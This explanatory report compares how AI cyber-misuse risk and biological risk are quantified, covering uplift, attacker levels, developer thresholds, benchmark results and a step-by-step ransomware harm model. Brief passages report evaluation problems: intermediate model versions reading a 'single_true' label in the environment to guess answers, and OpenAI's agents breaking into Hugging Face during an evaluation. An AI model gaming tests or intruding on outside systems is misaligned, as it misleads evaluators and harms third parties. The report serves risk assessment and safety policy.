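# Quantifying the cyber risk from AI misuse, and how the methods compare with those for biological risk

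## How misuse risk, uplift and thresholds are defined

Cyber misuse of AI is the use of AI systems to attack computers and networks, whether to steal data, extort money, spy or disrupt services. Current systems can write software, find flaws in existing software and operate a computer with little help, and these abilities are as useful to intruders as to defenders. Cybercrime was costly well before AI contributed much to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate in the hundreds of billions of dollars. How much AI adds to that figure is much harder to estimate, and the groups that have tried variously measure what a model can do, what an attack costs or what victims lose. Risk analysts in older industries such as nuclear power already have separate terms for these quantities.

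### Risk, hazard and harm

A risk, in that vocabulary, consists of a scenario, a likelihood and a severity: what happens, how probable it is and how bad it would be. "Hackers might use AI" is too loose to estimate. Murray and colleagues tighten it by naming an actor, a target and a method of attack. In one of their scenarios an organised criminal group gets into a small firm through an application that faces the internet, copies the firm's files, encrypts the originals and demands money. For a scenario that specific, likelihood and severity come down to four numbers:

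expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups attack small firms in a country and each makes 10 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000. If 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $250,000, there are 40 successful attacks a year and the expected annual harm is $10 million.

The result is an average, so it doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A 1-in-100 chance each year of a single $1 billion disaster also averages $10 million a year, but few governments would treat the two cases alike. The contribution of rare, very large events is called tail risk. Multiplying the four averages also assumes that the underlying quantities vary independently. If the groups with the best success rate also pick the richest victims, the true figure is above $10 million.

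A hazard is a source of possible harm, here a model capability such as finding a flaw in a widely used program. Harm is the damage victims suffer. For this hazard to cause harm, someone must want to attack, get the model to cooperate, find a target that has the flaw and finish before the defenders react. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues in which the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. Testing a model mainly helps estimate the first of these.

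### Baseline, marginal risk and uplift

The baseline is the estimated risk or performance when AI gives no significant help. In Murray and colleagues' cyber report, baseline attackers have either no AI or AI too weak to solve even the easiest task in the report's benchmarks. Marginal risk is the risk AI adds to the baseline. Uplift is how much AI changes what an actor can do, or the expected harm, compared with the same case without AI. If AI raised the invented $10 million a year to $20 million, the marginal risk would be $10 million a year and the uplift in harm would be twofold. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario uses AI to the full and that no safeguard stops them, so in this respect their marginal risk is closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

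It is tempting to read uplift in harm straight off uplift in skill. To see why that fails, split the 2% chance of success into four steps that must all succeed: getting in (10%), spreading through the network (50%), reaching the backups (50%) and locking the files (80%). Multiplied together, these give 2%. Now let AI help in different places:

| Invented case | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Expected annual harm |
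|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 10 | 2% | $10 million |
| AI makes file-locking flawless | 200 | 10 | 2.5% | $12.5 million |
| AI doubles the chance of getting in | 200 | 10 | 4% | $20 million |
| The same, and AI doubles the number of attempts | 200 | 20 | 4% | $40 million |
| The same, and 100 new groups join | 300 | 20 | 4% | $60 million |

A model could be twice or ten times as good as a human programmer at the file-locking step and still raise harm by no more than a quarter, because that step already worked most of the time. Raising the success rate of the hardest step increases harm by the same proportion. A model that only saves time may do more damage than either, if attackers use the saved time to make more attempts. The table also assumes that defenders don't respond. If they use the same model to find and patch the flaw first, they cancel some of the improvement in attackers'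 ability to get in.

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance of success per attack, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack bigger, richer or better-defended victims, which mostly raises the damage per successful attack.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out a structured argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous, uses a narrower definition of uplift than one based on harm. It counts only help that raises an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier. A tool that let an amateur run the same attack ten times as often would arguably provide no uplift under this definition but tenfold uplift under a harm-based one.

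The baseline for measuring uplift also varies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes trials that compare AI with existing tools such as search engines. The models from SaferAI, the organisation behind both Murray papers, compare it with a world in which AI is of no real use. Attackers now routinely use AI, so a new AI model could show a large uplift over no AI but very little over the model released six months earlier. Both figures would be correct, so readers can't interpret an uplift figure without knowing its baseline.

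### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a developer must apply further safeguards, such as "The model can attack a well-defended network from start to finish without human help." A risk threshold sets a limit in terms of harm and its likelihood, for example that no model may add more than $5 million a year to expected losses in the invented country. Aviation has used risk thresholds for decades. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

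According to the Frontier Model Forum, risk thresholds directly address what people care about, but the estimates behind them are so uncertain that developers struggle to apply them reliably. Capability thresholds are less direct but easier to test, and most developers have chosen them. Compute thresholds instead use the amount of training computation as a proxy for capability, which is simple to measure but only loosely related to danger. Outcome thresholds are defined by how much a model would help bring about a specific harmful scenario.

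Much of the practical difficulty comes from vague wording. Many capability thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves how much that is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for proposing to measure material uplift in controlled trials without stating how much uplift counts as material. Without that cut-off, a trial can measure uplift but cannot establish whether the model has crossed the threshold.

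### Who attacks: the OC scale

How much a person gains from AI depends on where that person starts, so risk models sort attackers by capacity. A yardstick that several of them share comes from RAND, an American research organisation, where Sella Nevo and colleagues devised it in 2024 to describe who might steal an AI developer's models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions of its five operational capacity levels, which in brief run as follows:

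| Level | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders |
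| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, so a skilled hacker who sends out a completely untargeted attack is running an OC1 operation. Murray and colleagues turn the levels into a scale of actors by defining an OC3 actor as one who performs OC3 operations at most. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it ignores that strong groups often run lower-level operations.

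The steps between levels are also uneven. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so "uplift by one level" is not a fixed amount. RAND's ratings of whether a given level can carry out a given attack also apply only to a single operation. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, 100 attempts give about an 87% chance of at least one success. With enough amateurs trying, an attack that is unlikely to work for any one of them can be close to certain to work at least once.

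*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a taxonomy to standardise descriptions of adversaries across cyber misuse and misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reports no earlier attempt to do this.

### The steps of an attack: MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, is the usual reference for the attack itself. MITRE (2026) says it is based on real-world observations. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (their aims) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). The part that covers company networks had 14 tactics when Murray and colleagues built their models on it. In April 2026, MITRE split one of these, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). That part had 15 tactics and 227 techniques as of the October 2026 release.

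An ordinary ransomware attack passes through all of them. A criminal group looks for a suitable manufacturer (Reconnaissance) and obtains the servers and accounts it needs (Resource Development). It enters through a flaw in an internet-facing application (Initial Access), runs its own code there (Execution) and makes sure it will keep its access after a restart (Persistence). It gains administrator rights (Privilege Escalation), makes its activity look normal (Stealth), interferes with the security software (Defense Impairment) and steals passwords (Credential Access). It uses the passwords to map the network (Discovery), move from machine to machine (Lateral Movement) and gather files worth stealing (Collection), while sending instructions to the machines it already controls (Command and Control). Then it copies the files out (Exfiltration), encrypts the originals (Impact) and demands payment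 both for the decryption key and for keeping quiet.

Murray and colleagues note that real attackers skip tactics, repeat them and use them out of order. Their calculations treat each included tactic as a simple success or failure and require all of them to succeed, which they acknowledge is a first approximation. This approach shows that small gains at every step can matter more than a large gain at one step, which a single test score does not show. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 35% of the time. If AI raises each step to 95%, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time.

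### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe the four numbers in the harm formula for a model that is not yet in use. Analysts therefore lean on key risk indicators, measurable things that serve as indirect evidence for those numbers, and on records and judgement. The main kinds are these:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring, useful for comparing models until saturation, when they solve nearly all of it and it no longer tells them apart.
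- A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver must break a deliberately weak system to find a hidden token; the benchmark Cybench, for example, consists of 40 of them.
- A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt a multi-step attack from start to finish, often with no defenders present, as the Frontier Model Forum cautions.
- A human uplift trial compares people working with AI against similar people working without it.
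- An incident record is an account of attacks that really happened, and it is far from complete, since national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.
- An expert estimate is a specialist's number for a quantity that nobody has measured, ideally with a range of uncertainty attached.

There are four approaches to turning such evidence into an assessment of cyber misuse risk. Most AI developers test what a model can do and compare the results with capability thresholds, as they also do for biological weapons. SaferAI and its collaborators model attacks step by step and calculate expected annual harm. A third approach measures how much AI reduces the resources needed for the most demanding steps of an attack, and revises the estimate as new evidence arrives. The fourth asks experts to estimate the total risk directly, without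 breaking it into parts. Cyber risk is usually compared with biological risk because developers' safety frameworks cover both, sometimes with the same phrase about material uplift in both thresholds. The evidence for the two is very different, though. Network attacks are frequent enough to count, even if the counts are poor, whereas Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years does little more than put an upper bound on the risk.

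## The case for testing capabilities against thresholds, as in biology

Most large AI developers handle misuse risk in the same way. They name an ability that would be dangerous if misused, test each new model for it, and add safeguards once a model has it or they can no longer rule it out. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developers also intend to test models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities, and to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

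OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies capability thresholds to three areas, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development because it could do damage before anyone outside the company had used it.

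Testing a model against a capability threshold does not require estimating how much harm the model will cause. This is a large part of the method's appeal in biology, where developers agree most closely on what the threshold should be.

### Why it suits biological weapons

Mass-casualty biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure AI's effect by counting them before and after its arrival, but testing a model before release at least produces a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.1% to 1%. That would mean 9,000 more expected deaths a year. Yet even after the increase, about nine decades in ten would pass without such an attack, so nobody could detect the change from the historical record in time to act on it.

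The second reason is that few people have the training to make a biological weapon. If missing expertise is what holds some others back, a model that supplies it could enlarge the pool of capable attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the frameworks of six member companies and finds that all of them use slight variations on one core threshold. The threshold is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". It adds that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, so it treats the threshold mainly as a trigger for further assessment or safeguards.

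Companies differ on what "other available resources" means. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta use whatever is publicly available now. A fixed year helps prevent small improvements from adding up unnoticed, a problem the Forum describes as shifting goalposts. If five successive models each improved a novice's chances by 30%, the chances would almost quadruple, though each improvement might look insignificant on its own.

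Testing directly whether a novice with a chatbot can make a biological weapon would be unethical, so developers test parts of the process, such as reasoning about experiments, finding materials and correcting laboratory procedures. The Forum recommends judging the results together, because a single result will rarely show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### What the biological tests measure

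Early tests were mostly multiple-choice exams. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), from 2024, has more than 3,600 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. GPT-4 got about 82% of the biology questions right when the benchmark appeared, which left little room to tell later models apart. LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published the same year, covers research skills such as reading figures, manipulating DNA sequences and spotting errors in protocols, and compares models with working biologists. It also lets a model decline to answer, so it can measure accuracy on attempted questions separately from overall accuracy.

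The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests knowledge that people usually learn by working in a lab. Its 322 questions describe practical virology problems, often with an image, and the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one, so guessing rarely works. In the 2025 paper that introduced the test, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks such benchmarks, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% under *Biological weapons development*.

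SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risk, maintains the VCT and three other knowledge tests. The scores below come from its 2026 reports on OpenAI's models: SecureBio on GPT-5.5, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and the SecureBio results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*.

| Test | Content | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
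|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | about 60% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern for misuse | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World Class Bio | 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% |

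Small gaps in the table mean little. SecureBio's June report puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, but the table implies a gap of 14, probably because the test set-up or the treatment of refusals changed between reports. The comparison with humans is more reliable. On all four tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every expert SecureBio had tested. This comparison is still limited because experts often answer only some of the questions. For example, GPT-5.5 beat everyone on World Class Bio except one specialist, who had answered just two questions.

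A more serious limit is that these tests compare a model with experts, while the threshold concerns what a novice can do with the model. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5. They concluded that, because its answers tended to stay at a conceptual level, it probably gave novices limited help but might still help experienced people choose a research direction. Trials with human participants are needed to measure how much of a model's knowledge a novice can apply in a laboratory.

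OpenAI has its own test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 procedures they had used, changed any published ones so that a model could not look them up, and wrote three questions on each about what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for High. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% when OpenAI adjusts for refusals. The company is considering retiring the test because it may be close to saturation.

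Newer tests give the model software tools and a job to finish. In one SecureBio test, the model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. A version of Astra without refusal training recovered 83% of the original tools' performance, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. Versions without refusal training help measure capability because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task.

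For the Critical level, where the concern is novel threats, OpenAI now asks models to predict the results of real experiments, most of them unpublished. The subjects are harmless stand-ins for dangerous design work:

| What the model predicts | Level OpenAI set | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a gene-therapy virus's shell will package properly | 0.60 (rank correlation) | 0.528 |
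| How single changes affect the activity of a human protein | 0.60 (R², a measure of fit) | 0.40 |
| How readily three bat coronaviruses enter cells with different mammals' receptors | 0.75 (composite score) | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next as a bacterial virus and plasmids evolve together | 9.40 or lower (prediction error) | 12.58 |

Astra reached none of the four levels, and on the first it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says levels like these are hard to set. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts for the last three, and it expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more.

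A test that OpenAI retired shows how unreliable such evidence can be. Models had to pick out which one of five proteins binds to a target, without being told how many did. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the computing environment that included "single_true". Astra then scored 0% on this test, against 7.6% for its weaker predecessor and a threshold of 30%. Little can be concluded from any of these numbers.

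Outsiders can seldom check for problems of this kind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a review of developers' published reports, found all of them weak on sample questions and on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts evaluators used to draw out a model's full ability. A low score after weak elicitation is weak evidence of what a determined user could get from the same model.

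With good elicitation, though, low scores are more useful than high ones. A model that cannot troubleshoot a routine experiment is unlikely to guide a novice through a hard one. If the model can troubleshoot it, there is one less reason for reassurance, but the model may still fail at everything else the novice needs. This is why so many decisions under these frameworks take the form "we cannot rule it out". The biological tests for High are also largely uninformative now, because leading models passed the expert scores some time ago and further gains don't show how much more a novice could do.

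### What the thresholds name

Developers wrote their cyber thresholds into the same frameworks, but in different terms. The table paraphrases four of them. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company still based its decisions on it in September 2026. The biological entries for Google DeepMind and Meta follow the Forum's comparison of May 2025. The cyber entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw.

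| Developer | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | **High:** gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help to create known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. **Critical:** develops zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
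| Anthropic | **CB-1:** significant help with known weapons. **CB-2:** significant help with novel weapons. (The 2025 versions named people with basic science backgrounds and moderately resourced state programmes.) | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by discovering chains of zero-days or running large, hard-to-detect intrusions |
| Google DeepMind | Significantly assists a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, so that the actor's ability to cause mass casualties rises substantially | Provides enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
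| Meta | Small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors become able to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network; automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage from fraud at scale |

The biological column mostly describes who gets help. None of the four cyber entries mentions an attacker, and three describe something the model can do, usually automating an attack or finding unknown flaws. However, OpenAI's Critical level in biology also includes automation, and Amazon's and Microsoft's cyber thresholds specify the attacker's skill. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly describes the industry consensus in cyber as two thresholds, one for non-expert uplift and one for autonomous attack.

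The difference in wording changes what a developer has to measure. Testing whether a model significantly helps a novice means measuring uplift, which requires a comparison group and a baseline. Evaluators need neither to test whether a model can discover a zero-day without human intervention, because they can give it real software and check whether the exploit works. In this respect the threshold method fits cyber better than biology, because testers can demonstrate most of the dangerous ability directly and need fewer stand-ins for it.

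A threshold stated as a feat is convenient, but it doesn't account for whether attackers could already do the same thing by other means, so a model might cross it and add little to the harm. The threshold might also miss a model that adds a great deal of harm by helping thousands of unskilled criminals run slightly better versions of ordinary attacks. The Forum lists as an open question whether to define uplift by the cumulative effect of many novices or by what one actor can achieve in a single large attack. It also notes that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most damage. The cumulative effect of many small attacks is less of a problem for biological thresholds, because a single successful biological attack could be the catastrophe that the threshold exists to prevent.

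Google DeepMind's cyber entry is unusual because it refers directly to expected harm. It is close to a risk threshold, but it gives no figure for "severe scale" or method for calculating the harm. Some companies specify less. Jackson and colleagues found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying thresholds, and that xAI had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but relied on a basic refusal policy for cyber.

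### How developers have applied them

Several important decisions came before anyone had shown that a model met the definition. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In the company's own trial, people planning a simulated weapons acquisition with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, below the fivefold gain that Anthropic had set as its mark of serious risk.

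OpenAI took the same step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had begun strengthening safeguards and expanding testing in June, as its models approached the High level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

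In February 2026, OpenAI classified a model as High in cyber for the first time, again as a precaution. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's tests for this level included an internal set of capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued software flaws. By September, it had retired both because they were saturated.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, although it also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It introduced protections against both kinds of risk. The CB-2 judgement shows why thresholds that describe a finished weapon are difficult to use. Evaluators can conclude that a model falls short of one by finding a single step at which it seems to fail, but to conclude that it has crossed one,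 they need evidence about nearly the whole process, which they cannot ethically collect. Anthropic avoided relying on its CB-2 judgement by protecting against CB-2 risks anyway, but in doing so it acted outside the rule that was supposed to trigger the protection.

OpenAI's decision on Astra rests on much more direct evidence. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that Astra does have Critical cyber capability, the first positive finding at that level. It cites three kinds of evidence.

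The weakest evidence is Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspects the model's training data included information about some of the flaws. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but succeeded by using a different one it recalled. So OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded on this set far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Finally, in tests led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

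An outside test also shows a large increase. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive security skills, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in a suite based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, these results are good evidence that Astra can do the kind of thing the Critical threshold describes. It is harder to say whether Astra can do so in "many" hardened critical systems, because the threshold gives no number. None of these tests measures how well an attack would work against a network whose defenders respond.

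In response to the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It had already paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause both to the early signs from Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Monitoring now uses roughly 20% of the computing power of the work it covers. OpenAI left Astra at High in biology, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

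Since then OpenAI has moved somewhat beyond the threshold procedure. In August it said it needed a broader approach than the existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety cases and a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and then to release. It says GPT-6.1 Astra is being held back because more time is needed to meet safety standards. The post is mostly about models that act without authorisation, and it does not link the hold to a new misuse threshold.

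### What a threshold cannot say, and the reply from precaution

The main objection to testing against thresholds is that it does not measure how much risk is present. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both counted as High in cyber, although the second is a later and stronger model. They would have the same label even if one added $10 million a year to expected losses and the other $1 billion. Jackson and colleagues argue that many cyber thresholds rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and connect weakly to evidence about real attacks. They want quantitative thresholds with stated uncertainty, so that developers can tell when a model is approaching one.

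The same gap appears in judging safeguards. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it published some measurements. On its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show how much harm remains. As with repeated attacks by amateurs, small chances add up. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers, including classifiers and account monitoring, that would stop some of them.

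Biological safeguards raise the same question. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, after its limited release, refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. A developer whose model crosses a threshold must have safeguards, but the threshold doesn't establish whether a 66% refusal rate is enough.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that precaution needs no such number. If the possible loss is enormous and a safeguard is fairly cheap, it makes sense to apply the safeguard before anyone knows how likely the loss is. A simple condition shows when this reasoning holds. Safeguards are worth having when

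chance of the disaster × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the safeguards

Suppose a hypothetical safeguard costs $100 million a year, including the value of legitimate uses it blocks, and halves the risk of a disaster. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard pays for itself when the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000. Experts may disagree widely about the chance of a biological catastrophe and still agree that they can't confidently put it below that. If the worst plausible loss is $1 billion, the chance has to exceed 20%, so the decision depends on whether the true figure is 5% or 50%.

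So precaution depends on numbers, but very rough ones are enough when the possible harm far outweighs the burden of taking precautions. Biological risk fits this description fairly well. So do the largest cyberattacks, such as one that disabled critical infrastructure across a country, but the ordinary intrusions and extortion that make up most recorded incidents fit it much less well. Whether one numerical limit on harm could cover both fields is a separate dispute.

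The burden on legitimate users also differs. Restricting detailed help with dangerous pathogens inconveniences a fairly small group of researchers, though their work can matter a lot, whereas finding software flaws is everyday work for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to close vulnerabilities. A safeguard that slows defenders more than attackers could increase losses, and a developer cannot tell from the threshold alone whether its safeguard does this.

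## The case for modelling expected harm step by step

Murray and colleagues try to estimate directly the harm that capability thresholds don't measure. Their cyber report, which SaferAI published in December 2025, contains nine models of cyberattacks that convert benchmark scores into expected yearly losses in dollars. To build each model, they choose a scenario, split it into factors, estimate what each factor would be without AI, pick benchmarks as indicators, ask experts how the factors would change with AI of a given strength, and combine the answers by simulation.

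### The precedent from nuclear safety

Part of the case for modelling expected harm step by step comes from the history of nuclear regulation. American regulators once held that even the worst reactor accident would do the public no harm, because physical barriers would contain any release. In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but very unlikely, which required estimating their probability. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to estimate such probabilities for reactors.

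Critics attacked the study, and in 1979 the Commission rejected part of its findings. But because the study set out its assumptions, critics could name the data or modelling choice they objected to, and later analysts could correct it. The study also found, unexpectedly, that much of the risk came from seemingly minor faults rather than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on. In March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island plant developed from such faults. Regulators later adopted numerical limits, including less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, or less than one a century for a fleet of 100 reactors.

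Murray and colleagues hope for a similar course in AI, where experts who disagree with a published estimate can say which part of it is wrong. The comparison is limited because attackers and defenders constantly adapt to each other, whereas engineers can measure how often a type of valve fails, and a safety report doesn't itself change how the valve behaves. The nuclear case is good evidence that a poor first estimate can be useful, but weaker evidence that estimates of cyber risk will become accurate.

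### Choosing nine scenarios

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack, or "vector". Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations in the example in their methodology paper. For the cyber report, they favoured attacks that are already common, dropped unrealistic ones such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and removed near-duplicates. They also left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make no real difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list. The last column of the table gives the direction of the result for AI as of October 2025, when they ran their final simulations.

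| Attacker | Attack | Target | Expected annual harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, then diverting payment of a genuine invoice | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Higher (largest increase) |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Smaller organisations with sensitive data, such as healthcare providers | Higher |
| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
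| OC3 | Flooding online services with traffic, sometimes for ransom | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of electricity supply | A regional utility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of electricity supply | A major utility serving several states | Higher |
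| OC5 | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Lower |

The selection favoured scenarios with some expected uplift, so the seven increases out of nine do not show what share of cybercrime AI worsens. The models also count only economic harm. This omits little for invoice fraud, but a long power cut can kill people, and the models leave those deaths out.

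### A ransomware attack without AI

The report sets out one baseline in full, the ransomware attack on a smaller firm. The attackers are a group of about ten "affiliates", who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operator and give the operator a share of the proceeds. They attack through a flaw in internet-facing software and aim for a ransom of roughly $100,000.

No register of such groups exists, so Murray and colleagues start with an assumed 700 affiliates worldwide and take about 200 of them to be groups of this calibre. They assume that 40% of those 200 target firms of this size (80 groups), that 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data (32), and that 29% of the 32 get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

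The number of attempts involves even more judgement. Estimates of attempts per group per year were about 150 based on staff time, 350 based on records of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay together. The final estimate was 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The estimates of 350 and 400 assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the chance in the finished model is 6.4%. Using 6.4% would raise them to roughly 550 and 625.

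For the chance of success, the model uses nine of the ATT&CK tactics. It treats two earlier ones, reconnaissance and resource development, as certain, because a group that fails at them never launches the attack. Three more drop out because they are optional or because other steps already reflect them. The estimates for the nine are:

- initial access 60%, execution 50%, privilege escalation 70%
- discovery 85%, lateral movement 65%, collection 90%
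- command and control 90%, exfiltration 85%, impact (encrypting the files) 80%

Multiplied together, they give 6.4%.

Damage has two parts. Recovery, including lost business, costs the victim about $650,000. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom per successful attack is $165,000. The total is $815,000, which Murray and colleagues round to $0.8 million:

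10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

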